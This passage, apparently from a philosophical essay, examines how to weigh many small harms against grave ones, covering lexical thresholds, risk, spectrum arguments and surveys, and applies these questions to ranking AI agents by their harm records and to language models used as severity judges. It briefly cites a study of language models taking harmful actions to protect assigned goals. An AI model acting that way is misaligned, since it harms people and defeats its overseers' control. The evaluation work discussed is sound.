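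| Day | Options | Rescuer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives or 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms or 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers or 1 life | 1 life |

By Wednesday evening, the rescuer has saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. The opposite choices would have saved twice as many of each. If the rescuer were offered both totals at once, they would obviously pick the larger one. A fixed lexical threshold avoids this particular case, because if arms can be weighed against lives and fingers against arms, all three must be on the same side of the threshold.

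Wu argues that principles linking single choices to a whole series also fail where nobody's life or health is at stake. Suppose nobody is obligated to give up a millionth of a dollar so that one stranger can gain a dollar. A person who faces that choice a million times is then permitted to keep the money each time. Yet it seems that they should give up one dollar in total if doing so would give a million strangers a dollar each.

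According to Wu, people facing a series of choices can either consider only what the present choice affects or plan the whole series for the best final result. In ordinary cases both methods give the same answer, so people don't notice the difference. Horton's principles require both methods at once, which Wu thinks is a mistake when they conflict.

Both methods lead to results that look wrong. A rescuer who considers only the present choice will end up saving the smaller total. If they could save either total at once on Monday, they would have to choose the larger one, so the right result would depend on whether they chose in one step or three. With the planning method, whom they should save on Monday can depend on whether they will live until Tuesday. Wu replies that each objection relies on the method it is meant to support, so neither should trouble someone who has firmly chosen a method.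 That is a fair reply to the charge of contradiction, but the results still look wrong.

An evaluator's choice is easier, because a company that adopts an agent for 10,000 episodes makes one decision with a large combined effect, even though the harms occur one at a time. The company is like a person who can cure every headache in the corridor with a single act. This counts against ignoring J's risk episode by episode, and it means Wu's defense of judging each choice separately offers little help here.

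### Lazar's hybrid of risks and outcomes

Lazar (2018), in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, tries to extend the relevance view to risk directly. He sets out four results that a successful extension should give:

- Many small risks can outweigh one large risk if the possible harms are equally serious.
- No number of headaches can outweigh a high risk of death for one person.
- Enough headaches can outweigh a low risk of death.
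- Enough headaches can sometimes outweigh a long series of low risks, even if the series will probably kill someone.

An ordinary calculation of expected value does not give the second result. Lazar imagines a doctor who can treat either one patient with a 99 percent chance of having a fatal illness or a billion people who each have a 10 percent chance of a headache. The relevance view gives the headaches no weight if the patient is ill, but full weight in the 1 percent of cases where the patient is healthy. With a billion people at risk, those cases are enough to give treating the headaches the higher expected value.

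Lazar then considers two other methods. If the doctor compares only the risks that individuals face, they will save one person from a 50 percent chance of death rather than any number of people from a chance of one in ten million each, even if thousands of them will die. If the doctor instead compares the harms that people might suffer, discounting each by its probability, the second and third results follow. The fourth doesn't, because a risk of one in 100,000, repeated 100,000 times, amounts to one expected death, which no number of headaches can outweigh. The same reasoning would forbid driving to a shop for popcorn, because the drive carries a small risk of death.

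Lazar's solution combines the two methods by asking how much risk a person would have a duty to accept to prevent the harms that others would suffer. Nobody has to accept a 90 percent chance of death, no matter how many headaches that would prevent, so a person facing that risk has a claim to protection. But Lazar thinks it plausible that someone has to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death to prevent nine million headaches, and in that case they have no claim. The headache sufferers may have no claims either, since each should put up with a headache to prevent an expected death. If nobody has a claim, the doctor should choose the option with the least total expected harm.

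An early version of this rule could allow someone to prevent half an expected death instead of 99. Lazar therefore adds that a group's claims are overridden whenever the relevant harms on the other side are greater in total. He doesn't say exactly how many expected deaths a person would have to risk their life to prevent, and he states the rule only for a choice between two options that endanger different groups.

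The larger problem is that the rule often gives the same ranking as the additive view. If it were extended to agents H and J with a billion users, probably nobody would have a claim, because J's extra risk to each person is one in a billion and H's users should put up with a misleading reply to prevent an expected death. The agents would then be ranked by weighted sum, and J would rank better if a death weighs as much as 50 million misleading replies. Lazar can still say that a rescuer should save one dying person rather than any number of people with headaches. But most of the harm an agent does comes from small risks to many users, and in those cases his rule would seldom prevent lesser harms from outweighing deaths.

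### Smith's cut-off for abnormal outcomes

Smith keeps the ordered pairs and looks for a better way to ignore tiny risks. He builds on work by Chad Lee-Stronach, who proposed both the pairs and a cut-off. In one version of the model, the decision-maker removes every outcome whose probability is below the cut-off, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and then calculates each option's expected pair. If the chance of a fatal crash on the way to the pharmacy is one in ten million and the cut-off is one in five million, the crash is removed. The drive then has an expected harm of (0, 0), compared with (0, 1) for leaving a friend with a headache.

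But the result depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Smith imagines a pile of ten million pills, of which ten are poisonous and the rest cure headaches. The chance of handing a friend a poisonous pill is one in a million, well above the cut-off. If each poisonous pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in ten million, so all ten fall below the cut-off and are ignored. If every harmless pill also counts separately, no outcomes remain and the calculation is impossible.

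An evaluator could make the same mistake without noticing. Suppose an agent causes a death in one episode out of 10,000, and the evaluator sorts the deaths into ten equally common types. With a cut-off of one in 50,000, the evaluator would ignore every type, although the overall probability of a death is five times the cut-off. Lee-Stronach proposes comparing each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome. This method never excludes every outcome, but Smith shows that describing outcomes more finely can still change the result.

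He therefore proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes rather than improbable ones. An outcome is abnormal if it would call for special explanation. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car has a fatal crash on a short trip, something must have gone wrong, such as a brake failure. If someone picks a pill at random and it turns out to be poisonous, there is nothing special to explain, whether the pile contains ten million pills or a billion. The friend may therefore drive to the pharmacy but may not hand over a pill. Probabilities still determine the expected harm of the remaining outcomes. Describing the outcomes in more detail can change a verdict, but Smith proves that beyond some point further detail makes no difference.

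This is the most complete defense of lexical priority against the problem of risk, but it has several drawbacks. Smith permits people to ignore abnormal outcomes but does not require it. On the ordinary calculation, the friend should not drive to the pharmacy, and Smith leaves open whether staying at home is also permissible. An evaluator ranking H and J needs a single answer, so they would have to adopt a stricter version of the theory than Smith does.

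He also admits that a very probable outcome can be abnormal enough to ignore, which he finds troubling. He suggests a more demanding cut-off when the stakes are high, but leaves a full treatment for later. The problem seems to be worst for repeated risks. In his model, an outcome that could happen in several ways is only as abnormal as the least abnormal of them. If a death on any one of a million drives would need a special explanation, then so would the outcome that at least one drive ends in death, even if that outcome is almost certain. The risks then don't add up to something forbidden, but only because the driver may ignore an almost certain death.

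Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson have criticized this approach, arguing that risks add up. Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, replies that a different interpretation of his theory partly avoids their criticisms. Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson raise three further objections to a closely related theory, and Smith answers them and suggests modifications in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. Stefánsson argues in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that modeling caution with lexical utilities has an undesirable consequence whichever option its defenders choose, such as cycles of choices or paralysis.

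It is also unclear which of an agent's harms would count as abnormal. If an agent deletes a patient's allergy record only because a disk failed at the wrong moment, and the patient dies, the death needs a special explanation. But many agents choose their actions partly at random, and a rare harmful action may need no more explanation than any other, like the poisonous pill in the pile. If so, an evaluator who follows Smith could never ignore that action, however rare, and tiny differences in death rates would again decide nearly every ranking.

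## Chains of small steps and whether "worse than" is transitive

The relevance view and the lexical threshold both need a line between the harms that can outweigh a death and the harms that cannot. The spectrum argument is meant to show that no such line exists. It goes from a grave harm to a trivial one through many small steps, and at each step enough cases of the slightly lesser harm seem to outweigh the greater one.

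### From a death to a headache

Norcross builds the chain upward from mild headaches. If everything worse than a mild headache were worse than any number of mild headaches, it would be better for billions of people to have mild headaches than for one person to sprain an ankle slightly. Almost nobody believes that, so enough headaches can outweigh a sprain. In the same way, enough sprained ankles can outweigh a broken one, and so on up to some kind of mutilation that would outweigh a single death if enough people suffered it.

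The argument has three premises:

1. Every link holds. However many people suffer one harm in the chain, it would be worse if some larger number of people suffered the next harm down.
2. The chain is finite, so a limited number of links connects death with a mild headache.
3. "Worse than" is transitive.

Together the premises entail that enough headaches outweigh a death. By the first premise, some number of mutilations, say 100, is worse than one death, and some number of broken ankles, say 10,000, is worse than the 100 mutilations. By transitivity, the 10,000 broken ankles are worse than the death. A million sprains might be worse than the broken ankles, and 100 million headaches worse than the sprains, in which case both are also worse than the death. The figures are arbitrary, but a finite chain always ends in a finite number of headaches.

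Unlike Norcross's argument about the drivers and the gas, the chain argument involves no probabilities, so nobody can answer it by saying that people misjudge small risks. Anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of its premises.

### Denying a link

Death is the most likely place for the chain to break, since it takes away everything a person has. But Norcross points out that anyone who breaks the chain there must accept that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. He finds a break further down the chain even less plausible.

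Dorsey places the break in the chain at the point where harms stop interfering with the projects that shape a life. Schönherr tests this view with two cases about Bob, who wants to be a trombonist. The first case compares two outcomes. In one, trombones start to give Bob terrible headaches, so he takes up the flute, his second choice. In the other, everyone in the world gets headaches not quite bad enough to upset their plans, so people with few plans get quite bad headaches. On Dorsey's view, Bob's lost project outweighs all these headaches, which is hard to believe.

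Dorsey could revise the view to give priority only to harms that ruin every project a person might have. In the second case, either Bob gets migraines that leave him unable to pursue anything, or everyone gets headaches so strong that they must give up all but one of their projects. The revised view still favors sparing Bob, even though billions of lives would be badly damaged. Schönherr denies that the trouble comes from vagueness about what a life project is. A million people could have serious migraines for a month without losing any project, and that would still seem worse than Bob's switch to the flute.

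These cases count against Dorsey because his threshold requires a point in the chain where a single case of one harm outweighs any number of cases of the next. *Millian superiorities* shows that one death can outweigh any number of headaches without such a point. The chain only has to contain two neighboring harms where enough cases of the worse one outweigh any number of cases of the lesser one.

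An evaluator could get such a ranking by counting every death as 1 and capping the totals for other harms. Suppose the first exposed medical file counts as 0.5 and each further one counts for less, so that their total approaches 2 but never reaches it, while the total for misleading replies likewise approaches 0.9. Enough files then outweigh one death, and enough replies outweigh one file, but no number of replies outweighs a death. No number of files outweighs two or more deaths. The ranking is transitive because it compares records by a single total. But like the caps that Steuwer and Smith criticize, it makes later victims count for less.

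Someone could also say that a death and a vast number of headaches are incomparable, meaning that neither is worse and they are not equally bad. Norcross replies that people who refuse to kill someone to cure headaches think the killing would be worse. If the two outcomes were incomparable, killing the person and leaving the headaches alone would be either both permissible or both impermissible.

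### A chain that never reaches the bottom

Dorsey's version of the argument has a weaker first premise, that every harm can be outweighed by enough instances of some lesser harm. Pummer (2017) notes in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity* that Ken Binmore and Voorhoeve, and separately Erik Carlson, showed that the conclusion does not follow from a premise of this kind, even with transitivity and a finite series of severities between the two ends.

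Broome (2025) explains in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy* that a chain whose steps keep shrinking may go on forever without reaching the mildest harm. Suppose severity starts at 24 and each step covers half the remaining distance to 8, giving 16, 12, 10, 9, 8.5 and so on. Every harm in this chain has a lesser successor, and enough cases of the successor may outweigh it, but the chain never reaches an exposed file at 8, let alone a misleading reply at 1. Broome argues that Temkin and Dorsey both overlook this possibility. He had already criticized Dorsey's argument in *No Argument against the Continuity of Value* (2010).

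The mistake is easy to make because two claims sound alike. The first is that for every harm, there is some reduction in severity small enough for greater numbers to make up for it. The second is that there is one fixed reduction that greater numbers can always make up for, whatever the harm. Broome illustrates the difference with an arrow in flight, which always has some distance left to cover but not always at least an inch. Only the second claim guarantees that a finite number of steps will reach the headaches.

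Schönherr accepts this point but thinks it shows only a mistake in wording, because anyone can write out a finite chain. His own chain starts with a young person's death, followed by serious migraines on seven days a week, then six, and so on down to one. Next comes a barely noticeable headache once a week, and the last step is a single barely noticeable headache that lasts one minute. Ten people with migraines on six days a week seem worse off together than one person with migraines on seven, and a hundred people with migraines on five days seem worse off than those ten.

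Broome answers the argument from finite chains for populations rather than headaches, asking whether enough lives barely worth living could be better than many excellent lives. If "better than" is transitive, claiming that a finite chain of improvements leads from the excellent lives to the barely worthwhile ones is equivalent to claiming that the latter would be better, so people who reject that conclusion have no reason to grant the chain. One of its steps must cross a level beyond which no increase in numbers helps, even if nobody can identify that step. Broome illustrates this with a row of coins, each heavier than the next by too little for any scale to detect. Somewhere the row passes from coins above the average weight to coins that are not, although no one can find the place.

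This shows that someone can consistently refuse to trade lives for headaches, but it doesn't make any of Schönherr's links look false. If the break comes between six days of migraine a week and five, then some number of six-day sufferers is worse than any number of five-day sufferers, which is very hard to accept. Broome doesn't need a break, since he thinks enough headaches can outweigh a life.

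The chain does not show that enough headaches to outweigh a death could ever occur. Schönherr's barely noticeable weekly headache is the twenty-fifth state in his chain. If each step required ten times as many people as the one before, outweighing one death would take 10²⁴ people with this headache, more than a hundred trillion times the world's present population.

### Giving up transitivity

Someone who accepts every link, and accepts that the chain is finite, but still thinks that a death is worse than any number of headaches has to reject transitivity. The best-known argument for rejecting it comes from the philosopher Stuart Rachels, and Temkin developed it further. It concerns pains within one life, so objections to adding up harms to different people don't apply.

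Temkin compares two years of excruciating torture with four years of slightly milder torture, then with eight years of something milder still, and so on down to a mildly annoying hangnail. At each step, the longer pain seems worse. Yet most people would choose a hangnail for an entire life, however long, over two years of torture. If all these judgments are correct, "worse than" is not transitive. According to Pummer, Temkin thinks there is strong reason both to reject transitivity and to keep it.

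Norcross doubts the judgment about the hangnail. After 24 doublings, the hangnail lasts more than 32 million years, and two years of torture would take up the same share of a life that long as 2.6 minutes would of an eighty-year life. He doesn't trust anyone's intuitions about such lives. Temkin suggests that twelve steps might be enough, just as twelve steps through barely different shades are enough to get from red to violet. The hangnail would then last 8,192 years. Norcross replies that the color comparison doesn't help, because nobody can say how much yellowish green would outweigh an hour of yellow.

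Norcross also argues from lives of different lengths. Suppose that Lisa lives for 1,000 years, two of them in torture and the rest in bliss, while Bart's life is just as blissful except for a constant hangnail. If Bart lived only an hour, Lisa's life would surely be better. So there should be some length for Bart's life, say 100 years, at which it is reasonable to be indifferent between the two. Now suppose Lisa gets another 10,000 years of bliss, and Bart gets enough extra years with his hangnail, say 10,900, to make the two additions equally good. Both lives now last 11,000 years and differ only in that Lisa has two years of torture and Bart has a hangnail throughout. Since neither original life was better and neither addition was better, Norcross concludes that neither of the longer lives is better, and that a long enough hangnail can be as bad as torture.

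People who reject transitivity may also reject the argument's assumption that equally good parts make equally good wholes. Hart denied something similar when he accepted that one agent could be better than another at each of two jobs but worse at both together.

Norcross also asks what could explain why torture is worse than a hangnail of any length. Whatever the explanation is, it must be a feature that torture has and the hangnail lacks. Some pain in the sequence must then be the first to lack it, and that pain would not be worse than the one before, which contradicts the judgment that every step makes things worse. This is a strong objection if the feature has to be one that each pain has or lacks on its own. Temkin takes seriously the Essentially Comparative View, on which how good or bad something is can depend on what we compare it with. The relevance view works this way too, since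 misleading replies count when compared with exposed files but not when compared with a death.

Hon-Lam Li (2006), in *Can Many Headaches Morally Outweigh a Human Life?*, rejects transitivity only for comparisons in which severity and numbers both change. He thinks such comparisons usually have no answer, but he makes an exception for death and near-death. By near-death he means becoming blind, deaf and limbless with a damaged mind. This is almost as bad as death, so we can treat the two as equal and let the numbers decide, which means a hundred near-deaths outweigh one death. We can repeat this for the next harm down, but every step treats two slightly different harms as equal, and approximate equality is not transitive.

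Li is right about approximation, but it is less clear that the error accumulates in a way that helps his argument. If each harm were 90 percent as bad as the one before and affected a hundred times as many people, the total harm would grow ninetyfold at every step. Li would object that severity and numbers can't be multiplied because they have no common scale. But then he has to explain why a hundred near-deaths are worse than one death, rather than only seeming worse when we ignore the difference in severity.

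The problem with giving up transitivity is clearest when someone has to choose among all the outcomes at once. Norcross describes a runaway trolley with three cars heading for a fork with three tracks. If any car takes the left track, one person will die; if any takes the middle track, a million people will break their legs; and if any takes the right track, ten billion people will have mild headaches. Unless the driver acts, one car will go down each track and all three harms will happen. He has three buttons, each of which sends all the cars down a single track.

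Suppose one death is better than a million broken legs, the broken legs are better than ten billion headaches, and the headaches are better than one death. Then whichever button the driver presses, another would have been better, and doing nothing is worst. If an act is permissible only when no alternative is better, nothing he can do is permissible. Some philosophers think such dilemmas exist, but most consequentialists do not.

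A more familiar objection to cyclic preferences is that people who have them will pay to go around in a circle. A company that prefers agent A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a small fee to replace B with A, another to replace A with C, and a third to replace C with B. It would then have the agent it started with and less money. Pummer thinks that arguments of this kind fail. A company that saw the circle coming could refuse to trade, whereas the trolley driver cannot avoid the problem by refusing to act.

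### A verdict that turns on a slight difference

People who accept every link in the chain usually do so because they think a large enough increase in numbers can always outweigh a slight drop in severity. Pummer calls the opposite view, that some slight drops cannot be outweighed this way, hypersensitivity. He argues that giving up transitivity does not avoid it.

His argument compares each pain in Temkin's sequence with the original two years of torture instead of with the pain before it. We can apply the same method to Norcross's chain, without assuming transitivity, by comparing every harm with one death. Most people say that enough mutilations are worse than one death but that no number of headaches is. If we ask the same question about every harm in between, the answer has to change somewhere, and it changes between two harms that differ only slightly. Enough cases of the first outweigh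 a death, but no number of cases of the second does.

So people who reject transitivity to keep both every link and the verdict on headaches still let a slight difference in severity outweigh any difference in numbers. They can reply that slight differences matter when we compare each of two neighboring harms with a third, but not when we compare the neighbors with each other. Pummer finds it very implausible to treat the two kinds of comparison so differently, and concludes that the spectrum argument gives at most weak reason to reject transitivity. He leaves open whether we should give up a link, the finite series of slight steps, or the verdict on headaches.

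This is a serious problem for Temkin's argument, but defenders of the relevance view will find it less surprising, because they already accept a cut-off and have a reason for it. The cut-off is still very abrupt. If a death has a weight of 24 and a harm counts against it only when its weight is at least a tenth as large, a million harms of weight 2.4 count for 2.4 million in total, but a million harms of weight 2.39 count for nothing. In a weighted sum, the same change would lower the total by less than half a percent.

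Spectrum arguments resemble the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Pummer's *Sorites on What Matters* quotes Parfit's reply that each step in the heap puzzle supposedly makes no difference, whereas each step in a spectrum argument makes things better or worse. Pummer thinks this is not enough to set the two puzzles apart, because the version that compares every harm with one death has much the same form as the heap puzzle. He still argues that they differ in content, so a solution to one need not solve the other. The stakes are also higher than in the heap puzzle, because the point at which headaches stop counting can decide who gets the medicine.

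### The cycle of the three agents

Agents A, B and C also form a short chain, from a death to exposed files to misleading replies. Under the relevance rule with a cut-off of a tenth, A ranks better than B and B ranks better than C, as before. But C ranks better than A, because misleading replies are relevant to exposed files, and A's misleading replies weigh 900 while C's exposed files weigh 96.

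Each agent beats one of the others and loses to the other, so no leaderboard can match all three comparisons. A score that gives each agent a single number cannot express these verdicts, just as it cannot express Taurek's view, and it will get at least one of the three wrong.

| Scoring rule | Order, best first | A better than B | B better than C | C better than A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count score | C, B, A | reversed | reversed | kept |
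| Weighted-sum score | B, C, A | reversed | kept | kept |
| Worst-case score | A, C, B | kept | reversed | reversed |
| Threshold rate (moderate or worse) | A, B, C | kept | kept | reversed |
| Tiered score (grave, then the rest) | C, A, B | kept | reversed | kept |

Under the weighted sum, both steps in the chain hold, so enough misleading replies outweigh a death. The step from the death to the exposed files fails under the tiered score, and the step from the files to the replies fails under the threshold rate. Both steps fail under the worst-case score. Misleading replies can also outweigh a death under the count score, but it ranks B behind C only because it ignores severity.

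### Breaking the cycle by an arbitrary rule

An evaluator who believes all three verdicts but has to publish a ranking could add a rule to settle the cycle, such as a knockout in which two agents meet and the winner meets the third. If A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C meet first, B wins and then loses to A. If A and C meet first, C wins and then loses to B. The agent that sits out the first round always wins, so whoever draws up the schedule chooses the winner.

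A rule that looks more reasonable drops the verdict with the smallest margin. If the evaluator counts only harms serious enough to matter beside the gravest harm on either side, the totals are 0 against 24 for A and B, 24 against 96 for B and C, and 96 against 900 for C and A. The differences are 24, 72 and 804, so the evaluator would drop the verdict that A is better than B, and the order would be B, C, A. If the evaluator measured margins by ratio instead, the smallest would be the fourfold margin between B and C, and the order would be C, A, B. B, the agent that caused a death, therefore ranks first if the evaluator subtracts and last if the evaluator divides.

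Counting victories gives a three-way tie, so A and B get equal scores although the evaluator believes that A is better. The result also depends on which agents are entered, even when B's behavior stays the same. If C's developer withdraws it, A beats B. If the developer instead enters a second, identical copy of C, B comes first with two victories, and everyone else has one.

An evaluator can avoid these results by publishing the three comparisons without an overall ranking. That is enough for a company choosing between two agents. A company choosing among all three is in much the same position as the trolley driver, except that it may be able to do without an agent.

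## How people and language models weigh many small harms against a large one

Evaluators usually get severity weights from human annotators or from language models used as judges. If most of their judgments fit one of the four positions, an evaluator could at least pick the matching score. Most of the evidence about people comes from health care, where a limited budget often forces a choice between treating many minor ailments and saving a few lives.

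### Oregon's list of treatments

In 1990 an Oregon state commission ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. It ranked them by cost per quality-adjusted life year, a measure that counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as less. Capping a tooth ranked above treating appendicitis that would otherwise kill the patient. The public was outraged, and Oregon stopped ranking treatments by cost-effectiveness.

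The commission had in effect used a weighted sum. A tooth cap does little good but costs little, so enough of them can do more good in total than one operation for the same money. We can't tell from the outrage whether people objected to the weights or to the adding. Agent B's first place could similarly be due to a mistake in the weights. If the weights were wrong, the commission could have given extra weight to people with severe conditions. A Norwegian committee later proposed counting a year of health three times as much for someone with a large health burden as for someone with a small one.

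*How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?* (Luptakova and Voorhoeve, 2023) shows that the Norwegian proposal still lets enough mild ailments outweigh a death. Suppose a mild ailment deprives each sufferer of a thousandth of a healthy year annually from age 20 to age 80. On the ordinary calculation, 1,000 cases are as bad as the death of one healthy 20-year-old, and the Norwegian proposal raises that number to 3,000. Someone who thinks no number of mild ailments can outweigh a death would reject both figures.

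### What surveys found

*Healthy Nails versus Long Lives* (Voorhoeve 2020) reviews four surveys that help to separate the two objections. Peter Ubel and colleagues (1996) asked American students how many people they would have to cure of a lesser ailment to equal the benefit of curing ten people of fatal appendicitis. The lesser ailment was either a cyst on the hand that occasionally hurt a little or a benign tumor that caused constant and often severe headaches. Laura Damschroder and colleagues (2007) asked a larger American sample to choose between curing ten people of quadriplegia and curing others of paraplegia or of paralysis in one foot. Korbinian Rueger (2015) ran the survey mentioned at the start, about headaches, paraplegia and one young person's life.

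Luptakova and Voorhoeve tried to improve on these surveys with a sample of British adults. Respondents chose between a program that would cure 100 people of a fatal disorder and one that would cure 100 people of a nail disease or of paraplegia. Those who chose to cure the fatal disorder then said how many people the other program would have to cure to be equally good, or said that no number would be enough.

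| Survey | Respondents | Greater harm | Refused every number of the milder harm | Refused every number of the more serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubel and colleagues | 42 US students | 10 deaths | 40.5% (cyst) | 4.8% (tumor) |
| Damschroder and colleagues | 827 US adults | 10 cases of quadriplegia | 23.6% (foot paralysis) | 4.1% (paraplegia) |
| Rueger | 532, mostly interested in philosophy | 1 death | 95.1% (headache) | 32.0% (paraplegia) |
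| Luptakova and Voorhoeve | 389 UK adults | 100 deaths | 71% (nail disease) | 13% (paraplegia) |

The figures for Damschroder and colleagues are estimates. In their survey, 40 percent of respondents preferred curing ten people with quadriplegia to curing any number of people with foot paralysis in a population of one million. When the researchers extended the question to the whole world, 59 percent of these preferences remained. Voorhoeve assumes that this share was the same for every pair of conditions.

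In each survey, refusals were much more common when the lesser harm was mild, as the relevance view and some lexical thresholds predict. But the share of people who refused varies too much to support any claim about what nearly everyone thinks. Tomlin quotes Temkin as saying that "virtually all agree" that fifty cases of a condition like quadriplegia are worse than virtually any number of minor nosebleeds, yet 59.5 percent of the students in Ubel's survey gave a finite number even for the cyst.

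The wording of the questions probably explains part of the difference. Ubel and colleagues asked which number would produce an equal benefit. Someone can think that curing a million cysts would produce more benefit than saving ten lives and still think it wrong to let ten people die for it. Rueger asked what one should do, which is closer to the philosophers' question, but his respondents had chosen to answer a survey about aggregation.

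Two other surveys give similar but less direct evidence. José Luis Pinto-Prades and Ángel López-Nicolás (1998) asked 83 Spanish students to choose between a unit that would save ten newborns and treatment for a very large number of people, such as 100,000, with a lesser condition. More than half chose the newborns when the condition was moderate pain. When it was a severe condition with extreme pain, the median respondent was willing to treat 225 people instead of saving the newborns.

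Frank Cowell, Bertil Tungodden and Marc Fleurbaey (2015) asked 642 British and Norwegian students about distributing income. A third agreed that every rich person, however many there were, should lose one pound if a single poor person gained enough, but rejected absolute priority for the poorest. Fleurbaey and Tungodden's theorem makes roughly this combination of views hard to maintain. However, a rich person may not notice the loss of a pound, so some of these students may not have counted it as a harm.

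### Answers that fit none of the positions

In the British survey, 33 percent of respondents gave the mixed answer, 12 percent always put the fatal disorder first, and 12 percent accepted that enough cases of either lesser condition could outweigh the deaths. The other 44 percent fit none of these patterns. Most of them did not give priority to the more severe condition even when both programs would cure 100 people. For paraplegia and the fatal disorder, 39 percent of all respondents gave the two programs equal priority. That share was still 29 percent after Luptakova and Voorhoeve excluded people who saw little difference in severity between the conditions.

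Some of these people may have been unwilling to choose. Others may share Taurek's assumption that a rescuer may make any choice the person in danger could permissibly make, such as preventing that person's paraplegia rather than saving a stranger's life.

Answers also depend on the role that respondents imagine. Damschroder and colleagues found that 32 percent gave equal priority to conditions of different severity when they judged the choice as detached evaluators, but only 21 percent did when they were responsible for the decision. The share fell to 12 percent when respondents were reminded that the other group would go untreated, and rose to 43 percent when they were asked which group would benefit more. Someone who grades an agent's logs is in the evaluator's position, so they may answer differently from someone who has to decide whether to use the agent.

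### The Dutch threshold

The Netherlands has used a threshold in its health policy. In 2006 an advisory council proposed that the government should not pay to treat any condition that takes less than 0.1 healthy years per year from the patient. Toenail fungus falls below this threshold, so no number of cases could outweigh a life. Erectile dysfunction, at 0.1, just reaches it. Above the threshold, the council multiplied a condition's yearly burden, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 80,000 euros to set the most the government should pay per healthy year gained.

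Voorhoeve works out what this implies:

- Saving a 20-year-old who would live to 80 gains 60 healthy years at up to €80,000 each, or €4.8 million.
- Preventing ten years of erectile dysfunction gains one healthy year at up to €8,000, so 600 cases are worth as much as the life.
- Preventing 60 years of paraplegia, with a burden of 0.3, gains 18 healthy years at up to €24,000 each, or €432,000. Twelve cases are therefore worth more than the life.

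The government first rejected the plan, but a later coalition endorsed its outline in 2012. The Dutch health care institute now accepts costs of up to €20,000 per healthy year gained for burdens from 0.1 to 0.4, up to €50,000 for burdens up to 0.7, and up to €80,000 above that.

A similar rule for agents would give misleading replies a weight of zero, as an evaluator does by comparing every harm with a death.

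Voorhoeve supports a rule of this kind but thinks the council should have measured the loss over a whole life instead of the yearly burden. A patient who has an illness with a yearly burden of 0.09 for 60 years loses 5.4 healthy years, yet the council would pay nothing to cure it. Voorhoeve would set the threshold at about four healthy months or less, because he doubts that anyone must give up more than a few months of life to save a young stranger.

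Broome objects that hardly anyone in health care believes in such a rule. He has never heard anyone complain that British hospitals give patients painkillers for headaches, though the money would eventually be enough to cure a few people of severe illnesses. Voorhoeve replies that comfortable patients communicate better and recover more easily, and that free treatment for small ailments makes citizens more willing to fund the health service. He adds that some ailments are minor for most patients but serious for a few, and that treating everybody can be cheaper than identifying those few.

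An evaluator who marks a misleading reply as minor because it usually wastes only a few minutes will miss the user who skips a necessary medicine because of it. Grading what happened to each user would put that reply in a higher category, so the evaluator could take it seriously without letting minor harms outweigh grave ones.

### Turning answers into weights

Suppose an evaluator asks annotators how many misleading replies are as bad as one death and uses the median answer as the weight of a death. If 40 percent say that no number is enough, the median is still finite. If 71 percent say so, there is no finite median, so the evaluator cannot calculate a weighted sum. The evaluator could get a finite median by dropping those answers, but the weight would then come only from the minority who already accept the additive view.

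Evaluators can avoid these refusals by asking annotators to rate one harm at a time, but the ratings won't show the disagreement. In the British survey, people rated how difficult it would be to live with each condition on a scale from 0 to 100, and the fatal disorder scored about 82 points more than the nail disease on average. If the fatal disorder had scored 100, the nail disease would have scored 18, and six cases of nail disease would have added up to more than one death. Yet 71 percent of the same people said that no number of cases could outweigh a death. The respondents did not intend their ratings to be added together, and annotators who rate an agent's violations from 0 to 5 may not either.

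### Tests of language models

Language models can answer thousands of such questions cheaply, but their answers may not follow any stable ranking. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as acts of disloyalty and acts that cause emotional harm, and asked which was morally worse. They used six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They measured the probability each model assigned to each answer.

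They then checked whether a transitive ranking could explain each set. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking predicted the model's choice at least half the time for every pair. Only 8 sets met a stricter test, which required at least 90% of the time. Thirteen sets passed a third test, which allowed the model to switch among several transitive rankings. Reversing the order of the descriptions changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 cases.

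When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had transitive rankings, which were nearly the same. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking in any single set. Wasson and colleagues call this an "aggregation artifact", using "aggregation" to mean averaging answers rather than adding up harms.

An invented example shows how averaging can produce a ranking that was never there. The numbers are the probability that a judge calls the first wrong worse than the second:

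| Comparison | First wording | Second wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betrayal or theft | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Theft or lie | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Betrayal or lie | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

With the first wording, betrayal ranks worse than theft, theft worse than lying, and lying worse than betrayal. The second wording produces the same cycle in reverse. In the averages, betrayal ranks worst, followed by theft and then lying.

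The models in this study answered without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues note that models can reach different conclusions when they reason. Rankings might also reasonably differ between mild and severe wrongs, but a ranking that depends on which description comes first is harder to justify. This order effect is also poor evidence that the models follow the relevance view, because the cycles in that view come from the severity of the harms and would not change with the order of presentation.

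Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, got much more orderly results from one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They asked it which of two harmful actions was more severe, for harms ranging from short delays to 100 deaths, and fitted a scale on which the probability of choosing harm *j* over harm *k* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*v*ⱼ − *v*ₖ))

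where *v* is a harm's position on the scale. The scale predicted the more likely choice for 98 percent of the pairs.

The positions on a scale like this cannot be used as weights in a weighted sum. Only the differences between positions affect the probabilities, so adding the same number to every position would not change how well the scale fits, but it could change the agents' ranking under the weighted sum. Jaipersaud and Creager center their scale on zero, so some harms have negative values, which would count in an agent's favor.

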